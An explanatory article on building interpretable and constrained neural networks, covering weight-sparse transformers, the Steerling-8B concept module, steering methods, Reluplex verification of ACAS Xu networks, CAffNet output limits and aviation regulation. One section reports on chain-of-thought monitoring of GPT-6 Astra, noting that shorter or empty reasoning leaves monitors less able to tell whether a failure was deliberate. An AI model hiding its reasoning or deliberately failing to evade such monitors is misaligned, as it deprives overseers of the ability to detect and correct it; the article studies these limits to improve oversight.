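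Many neurosymbolic systems can't represent this kind of doubt. DeepProbLog, one of the systems that Marconato and colleagues analyse, treats the concepts as independent given the image. If each of the two concepts has a 50% chance of being present, there is a 25% chance that neither is, so the car stops with a probability of only 75%. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards a confident choice, which may be the wrong one. To stay uncertain without the penalty, a system has to assign probabilities to combinations of concepts. Even then, the uncertainty only shows that the concepts are ambiguous, and someone still has to supply labels or tasks that distinguish them.

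The architecture can also rule out wrong mappings. If one detector receives only the part of the image with the traffic light, and another only the road, the correct mapping is the only one of the 27 that still fits. This requires no concept labels, but somebody has to know where the lights will appear. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead proposes an architecture based on prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept.

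Whichever remedy is used, the concepts need to be tested separately before anyone reuses them under a different rule. In the car example, a small set of labelled images would be enough to reveal the swap, as long as it includes pedestrians at green lights and red lights on empty roads.

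## Language models built to be easier to interpret

The symmetries, graphs, algorithms and lists of concepts in the earlier cases all came from problems that people already understood. General language has no symmetry that simple, so researchers who want a language model they can inspect have put structure into the model's internal computation. OpenAI trained small models in which nearly every weight is zero. Guide Labs built a larger model whose output is a sum of contributions, some from named concepts.

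### The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but the architecture does not force the text to match the computation behind the answer. In a 2025 paper, researchers including several from OpenAI called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

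In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors could learn substantially less from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, than from that of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer. But Astra could also do many more tasks than its predecessors without any written reasoning. In those cases a monitor has only the model's actions, which often don't show whether a failure was deliberate.

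OpenAI also found that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than the previous model. Its less informative reasoning is therefore not evidence of worse behaviour, but it does make bad behaviour harder to rule out. For this reason, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary language model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

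Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This method strictly limits the number of nonzero weights, but it does not guarantee that a person can make sense of them.

To find out whether they do, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations each. In one of them, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it. They put an on/off switch on every neuron and on the other points where information enters or leaves a layer. They then left the weights alone and trained only the switches, to minimise

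error on the task + k × number of switches left on,

where k sets the price of each switch. A part that is switched off keeps its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input. The search stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting code in general. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Part of this difference comes from how they counted connections. Their method removes neurons, not single connections, so if ten neurons in a dense circuit send their output to ten others, all 100 connections are counted, including negligible ones. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which confirms that the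 model depends on it.

### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer takes its input from that list and adds its results to it. In the circuit for quotation marks, an early layer calculates two numbers per token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark. It then copies the second number to the current position, where a positive value makes a double mark more likely and a negative value a single one. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (the points with switches) and nine connections.

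The circuit for brackets provides stronger evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. To close a list inside another list, the model has to write two brackets instead of one. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each mark is 1 and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.10. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and we would expect the model to close it with only one bracket.

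The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. An explanation that correctly predicts new failures is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples used to find it. Such explanations take a lot of work, about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits Gao and colleagues explained.

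### Compute, scale and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense matrix multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, so skipping scattered zeros reduces running time much less than it reduces the number of operations. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or the abilities of the best models.

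Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also served other functions. The circuits also failed a stricter test than replacing the switched-off parts with their averages. To pass the stricter test, a circuit should work equally well when irrelevant parts are given any values they take on other text.

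Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's activation for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The results are encouraging, but both models had only four layers, and the dense model might use the same information but compute it differently.

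### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain how a model does a chosen task, but a weight in a circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a description of each weight that holds across all the text a model was built for. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

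To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, because restoring the weight everywhere would undo all the damage without explaining anything.

On fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. Those two models also differ in their training data. Drori's pair of story-writing models share an architecture and give a fairer comparison, with 9.6% of the weights passing in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the weights left in the sparse models still have no short description that passes. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters,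 not what it contributes.

### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs leaves the wiring dense and adds structure just before the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. It fills in masked tokens block by block instead of always predicting the next one. A concept module splits the model's final list of numbers for each token, h, into three parts:

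h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and a learned direction, a list of numbers as long as h. The concept contributes its strength multiplied by its direction. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is also a sum, with one term for each concept and one for the remainder.

The 33,732 named concepts come from a library that Guide Labs built with language models from millions of documents. The labels indicate which concepts occur in a passage but not at which tokens. Training therefore combines the strengths kₜ at the separate tokens into one value for the passage:

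1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this value towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept module. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module reduced performance slightly and that the gap did not grow with scale. This is the best evidence so far that named concepts need not make a language model much weaker, but it comes from the company that makes Steerling-8B, and the models tested are far smaller than today's best.

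### What an exact sum leaves open

The split into concepts is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. The sum would be exact even if the names were assigned at random, so it matters more how much the named concepts contribute and whether their names are right.

One of the paper's measures, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed, rather than from the remainder. Suppose named concepts add 2 points to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 3.5 and the remainder adds 0.5. The concept contribution is 5.5/6, or 92%, but only a third of the score comes from concepts with names that a person could check.

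Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 34 concepts, participants saw words unusually common in passages with that label and rated how well several names fitted them. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. This is good evidence for the labelling method, but it covers a tiny part of the library and doesn't test what a concept's strength represents inside the model. As in the image models, a concept's strength can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Training reduces this problem by sometimes replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels.

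Even with perfect names, the sum would explain only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers determine the strengths, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not make the whole model understandable.

### Editing a concept

If a named concept controls the output, changing its strength should change the text accordingly. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by, for example, setting the "sport" neuron to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about sport. Steerability scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. Without an additional adversarial training step, the score was close to that of random text, so connecting a named neuron to the output is not enough to give it control.

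Madsen and colleagues strengthen a concept in Steerling-8B by adding its direction to the model's activations from a chosen layer onwards. Suppressing a concept was more complicated. Subtracting the concept for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of publishing words, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the concept had been slightly lowering them. The final method reduces only the scores of words that the concept favours. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates suppression on a request that had led to a harmful answer, but one example can't show how often the method works or what else it changes.

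An outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), was less favourable. It edited concept strengths in Steerling-8B and applied other methods to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. It concluded, in the words of its full title, that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". A model can therefore contain the information needed for a right answer even when users have no way to make it produce that answer.

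This result may not apply to every kind of edit, because the study replaced the strengths in the concept module, while Madsen and colleagues also change earlier layers. The study also describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them as medical.

### Analysing ordinary models after training

The main alternative is to train a model normally and look for its concepts afterwards. Researchers can find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as refusing a request, and then add or subtract it while the model runs. This requires no change to training, so it doesn't make the model less capable, and it works on existing models. Gao and colleagues cite work by Ameisen and colleagues that traced circuits for a variety of behaviours in commercial models but did not fully explain how the models' attention heads work.

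Madsen and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect an ordinary model to store concepts in a form people can recover. A classifier may detect a concept in the activations even if the model never uses it. They also cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into many features. In that study, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random parts did as well as fully trained ones in some tests.

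*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that existing steering methods were very sensitive to small choices. Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to which tokens and layers the researchers used to find each concept's direction. Ordinary models therefore contain many more usable concepts than earlier attempts suggested, and Madsen and colleagues go too far when they call steering without prompts "not possible in other existing models". But the same result means that failing to find a concept is poor evidence that it is absent, which is a serious problem for anyone checking a model for dangerous concepts.

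The strength of the edit matters too. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), success rose and then fell as the edit got stronger, because weak edits had too little effect and strong ones overshot. With one method, the useful range for one model was more than 20 times smaller than for two others. Steerling-8B calculates the strength from the largest effect that a concept's direction can have on any token's score, which is convenient but does not guarantee good text.

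### Behaviour that nobody thought to look for

The hardest task for safety is finding unwanted behaviour that nobody has described in advance. No one has shown that sparse wiring or named concepts can reveal every such behaviour, even in a small model. Only eight of Steerling-8B's 33,732 labels concern alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A harmful tendency without a label could still affect the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

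Pruning also requires someone to choose a task first. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to trace circuits without choosing a task, by following the connections from neuron to neuron. This looks feasible for the quotation-mark circuit, which uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model. The bracket circuit only counts brackets, but its main components have 283 such connections, and parts left out of the simplified explanation add another 1,217. The researchers think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without knowing the task.

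Gao and colleagues can't make the best models sparse, so they suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuit patterns in stronger dense models. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to one of the best dense models on a narrow range of tasks, such as ones involving deception. This would take much less compute than explaining the whole model, but it would cover only the kinds of deception that the researchers included. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that use a model's activations instead of its chain of thought. Such monitors can be added to a model like Astra without rebuilding it, but they will need testing on misbehaviour that their designers didn't use in developing them.

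## Aircraft collision avoidance and networks with enforced limits

The most dangerous mistakes in aircraft collision avoidance are easier to describe in advance than those of a language model, whose possible misbehaviours nobody can list in full. For instance, the system must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on. Engineers can write such a rule as limits on a few numbers, then use software to try to prove that a network satisfies it for every input within those limits. They can also design the network so that it cannot break the rule.

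### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined an early prototype of these networks.

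Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of both. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

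An earlier way of testing the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs can vary continuously, so there are always untested situations between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues instead wrote specifications that cover whole ranges of inputs. One of them, for a head-on approach, applies when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft,
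- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

### How Reluplex proves a property

Reluplex is a verifier, a program that searches for an input that breaks a specification. For the head-on rule, this would be an input within the listed ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If Reluplex finds one, engineers can run this counterexample through the network and examine the mistake. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in those ranges.

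The search is difficult because the networks use a nonlinear function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each hidden unit is either active, passing on the number it receives, or inactive, passing on 0. If we knew which units were active, the rest of the problem would be linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

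Reluplex puts off deciding which units are active for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input x and two hidden units. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every number at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

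1. The output is too low, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. For the sum to be right, the unit that receives x must pass on 0.5.
3. That unit currently receives 0, so Reluplex raises this number to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5.
4. The other unit now receives −0.5 and correctly passes on 0.

Every condition holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex never had to guess whether a unit was active.

Now suppose we ask whether the same network can output more than 1 for any input x between 0 and 1. The unit that receives −x never gets a positive number, so it always passes on 0. The other passes on x, which is at most 1, so the output cannot exceed 1. Reluplex derives bounds like these throughout its search. When repairs to a unit keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often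 settled all the others.

### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks and found a counterexample in 36, and the other five timed out. The table shows six of the ten properties.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
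|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Head-on approach: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
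| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row showed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from a specification that was too strict. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. A verifier cannot distinguish a faulty network from an overly strict specification, so people have to examine each counterexample.

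The proof for the head-on case rules out one gross error, but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the system's own aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A network could also satisfy the rule by advising a turn in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that analysed a table-based controller of this family and looked for regions where collisions cannot occur.

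Another limitation is that Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee correct answers.

### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Verifiers have become much faster. Most of the times that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists for a single ACAS Xu query are between 1 and 100 seconds. Tools can still differ widely on the same query, and in one case the fastest took 2.4 seconds and the slowest took 51. Reluplex had needed about 11 minutes per network to prove the head-on rule, which was one of its quicker proofs. Newer hardware may explain some of the speedup.

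Larger ranges of inputs remain harder to verify. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same when every input changes by at most a small amount δ. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but four hours with δ = 0.1. Each proof covers only the inputs near its starting point. Global robustness requires the same stability around every possible input, so the verifier has to compare all pairs of nearby inputs.

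Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, report that local checks now work on networks with thousands of units, while earlier global checks had reached only 15. Their tool checks global robustness in networks with 500 units, or with six layers of 50 units, the size of an ACAS Xu network. It uses a weaker definition of robustness, in which two nearby inputs may get different answers if the network has low confidence in either answer. This definition makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases.

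The tool gains speed by calculating with ranges that may be wider than the true ones. With this kind of verifier, a failed proof does not mean that the network has a fault. Athavale and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true output is never above 2, but the method they build on calculates a range from 0 to 3. It could prove that the output stays below 3.5 but not below 2.5, although both are true.

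### Monotone networks and bounded rates of change

Designers can avoid counterexamples and timeouts by building the property into the network as a hard constraint, as they did with energy conservation in interatomic potentials. Monotonicity and a bounded rate of change are two common properties to build in.

In a monotone network, the output never falls when a chosen input rises. This would suit a network that predicts braking distance, because a faster car never stops in a shorter distance under the same conditions. The simplest method is to forbid negative weights on every path from speed to the output. With those weights and ReLU units, whose output never falls as their input rises, a higher speed cannot lower the predicted distance. A side effect is that the prediction can rise ever more steeply with speed but cannot level off. This does no harm for braking distance, but it would for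 a quantity that approaches a maximum.

A network with a bounded rate of change satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, where L is a fixed number. Each layer's table of weights can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a certain factor, which one can calculate, and ReLU never increases it. If three layers have factors of 2, 1.5 and 3, then L is at most 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. A designer can rescale every table so that its factor is at most 1, which also limits L to 1.

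Limiting how fast a network's scores can change gives a local robustness guarantee without any search. Suppose no score can change by more than 1 per unit of change in the input, and the best advisory leads the next by 0.5. The input then has to change by at least 0.25 before the advisory can change. The drawback is that the scores cannot change abruptly, even where the correct ones do.

The numerical size of a change to an input also does not always match the size of the change in the world. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, criticises robustness research on images for considering mainly changes of limited numerical size. In practice, rain, fog or alterations to the scene can change many pixels by a large amount.

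### Projecting an output onto the allowed set

A designer can also leave the network unrestricted and add a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with an allowed one, usually the nearest. This is called projection. If the limit on acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, a proposed value of 3 becomes 2, and a proposed value of 1 stays the same.

The limit can depend on the situation. Suppose the limit on a vehicle's acceleration is (d − 20)/10, where d is the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead. If the sensor reads 40 metres, the limit is 2. If the true distance is 10 metres, the limit should have been −1, so the vehicle should brake. An output of 2 respects the calculated limit, so the guarantee holds, but the vehicle speeds up towards the one in front. A rule applied to wrongly recognised concepts, such as a pedestrian mistaken for a red light, fails in the same way.

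Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, developed a layer that enforces any number of limits of the form

A(x)y ≤ b(x),

where x is the input and y the output. The limits have to be linear in the output, but A and b can change with the input.

With several limits, correcting one violation can leave another. Suppose a vehicle has two motors. The first may draw at most 2 units of power and both together at most 3, but the network outputs 3 and 1.5. Reducing the first motor to 2 leaves the total too high, at 3.5. Reducing both by 0.75 brings the total to 3 but leaves the first at 2.25. Applying both limits at once gives 2 and 1, which is allowed. CAffNet calculates one candidate for each combination of limits, discards those that still violate a limit and keeps the candidate closest to the original output. A second trained network can move candidates along the edge of the allowed set,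 for instance to a point that suits the task better than the nearest one.

Zhao and colleagues proved that at least one candidate is allowed whenever an allowed output exists. This condition can fail in an emergency. If avoiding a crash requires braking at 10 metres per second squared and the brakes can reach only 8, no output satisfies both limits, and the theorem does not apply.

### CAffNet compared with penalties and later correction

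Zhao and colleagues compared CAffNet with an ordinary network trained with a penalty for violations, and with HardNet, an earlier projection method. HardNet's guarantee holds only if the limits are independent and there are not too many of them. All three test tasks had more limits than outputs, which favours CAffNet. The table shows the version of CAffNet based on an ordinary feedforward network.

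| Task and measure | Penalty | HardNet | CAffNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve: largest violation | 0.0074 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| Fitting a curve: mean squared error | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |
| Solving optimisation problems: equations violated | 100% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Solving optimisation problems: time for the test set | 1.2 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,298 ms |
| Steering a robot: limits violated | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
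| Steering a robot: cost (lower is better) | 438,000 | 451,000 | 862,000 |

CAffNet never violated a limit. The evidence that it is also more accurate is weak, because the errors on the curve varied more between the five training runs than between the methods.

On the optimisation problems, CAffNet took about 1,100 times as long as the penalty network. The task has five inequalities and three equations, and CAffNet treats each equation as two inequalities, which makes 11 limits and 1,023 combinations of up to five. Leaving out some of the combinations cut the time by about 45% without changing the results. CAffNet was still about 20 times faster than a conventional solver, and its solutions were nearly as good. Although a transformer version of CAffNet also respected every limit, its solutions were worse on average than the penalty network's.

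In the robot task, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles. Zhao and colleagues enforced this by limiting how fast the vehicle could approach an obstacle. At a distance of h metres, it could approach at no more than about h metres per second, so it had to slow down as it got closer. CAffNet guided the vehicle close to the goal without a collision, while both other methods hit obstacles. CAffNet scored about twice as high as they did on a measure that combines distance from the goal with control effort, where lower is better. This is probably partly because its vehicle went around obstacles that the others drove into.

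Zhao and colleagues also added the projection to an ordinary network after training, and the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. The projection gives the same guarantee whether it is added before or after training, but a network that trains with it can learn to propose commands that still work after correction. They report this comparison only briefly and for one task, and none of the tests used a physical robot.

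Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantees cover only the specified limits, and only under the stated assumptions. The guarantees do not ensure that the list of limits is complete, that the model of the vehicle is accurate or that conditions in use match those in the tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend independent validation, monitoring and a safety analysis for each application.

### By design, during learning or after training

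*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places methods like these on a scale of assurance. The scale runs from networks trained without any requirements, which need outside testing, to networks built so that they must meet the requirements. Methods that impose requirements during learning or check them after training lie in between.

| Stage | Example | What is certain | What can still go wrong |
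|---|---|---|---|
| By design | Monotone network, CAffNet | The limit holds whatever the weights are | The limit is incomplete or rests on a wrong reading |
| During learning | Penalty for violations | Nothing about any particular input | Violations that tests did not find |
| After training | Reluplex | A proved property holds for the whole range of inputs | A counterexample, a timeout or an unsuitable specification |

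The stage does not determine how strong the guarantee is. Apart from rounding errors, a completed Reluplex proof is as strong as an architecture that enforces the same property, and much stronger than a penalty. Checking afterwards also lets engineers test a rule that nobody thought of when designing the network. The categories also overlap. Chiatti and colleagues place layers that block forbidden outputs in the middle of their scale, although CAffNet works in a similar way and guarantees its limits by design.

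Methods from different stages can also support each other. Discrete networks that imitate algorithms have so few possible transitions that researchers could check them all by hand, which would be impossible for an ordinary network.

### What aviation regulators ask for

European rules for machine learning in aviation are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

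The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. An uncrewed aircraft that avoids collisions without anyone able to intervene would fall into a higher category, which EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, does not cover Level 3, but a draft from June 2026 extends the guidance to it.

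In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence an applicant should provide. Authorities should ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. They should also ask how the applicant verified that the model performs well enough, generalises and is robust, including in abnormal situations and edge cases. After approval, operators have to watch for declining performance and changes in the data. The amount of evidence should match the risk.

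The paper does not list architecture as a separate kind of evidence, but an architectural guarantee could count towards verification and robustness, as a Reluplex proof could, if the applicant links it to the aircraft's safety assessment. The applicant would still need evidence about data and monitoring, because EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. EASA also suggests that AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This indicates that EASA gives weight to checks made outside the network.

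### Hazards that nobody can write as a formula

One objection to all these methods is that few important hazards can be expressed as numerical limits. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case, because each of its networks has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning. A car with a camera receives millions of pixel values, and no known formula over pixels defines a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. Engineers can train a second network to recognise pedestrians and limit what the car does when that network detects one. But the guarantee then depends on the detector, just as the acceleration limit depended on the distance reading.

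Other hazards develop over many steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal languages for stating requirements over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An engineer could use one to require that two aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart for the next 60 seconds. Proving this requires a model of how both aircraft will move, and the intruder's pilot may not behave as the model assumes. When a proof is out of reach, engineers can search for a counterexample using a less demanding method called falsification, but failing to find one does not show that the system is safe.

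The objection is strongest for open-ended systems such as language models. Developers may want a model never to help with fraud, but the same letter can be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it and whether its claims are true. Chiatti and colleagues mention methods that force a language model's output to follow a given grammar. These can guarantee that a script for deleting files has valid syntax, but not that it deletes the right files.

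For some hazards, developers can limit a model's actions instead of judging what its words mean. A payment system could block any transfer above €100, and nobody would need to understand the model to rely on that limit. But the model could still make 50 transfers of €99 to a fraudster. A daily limit on the total would prevent that, but only if the developers had anticipated the problem.
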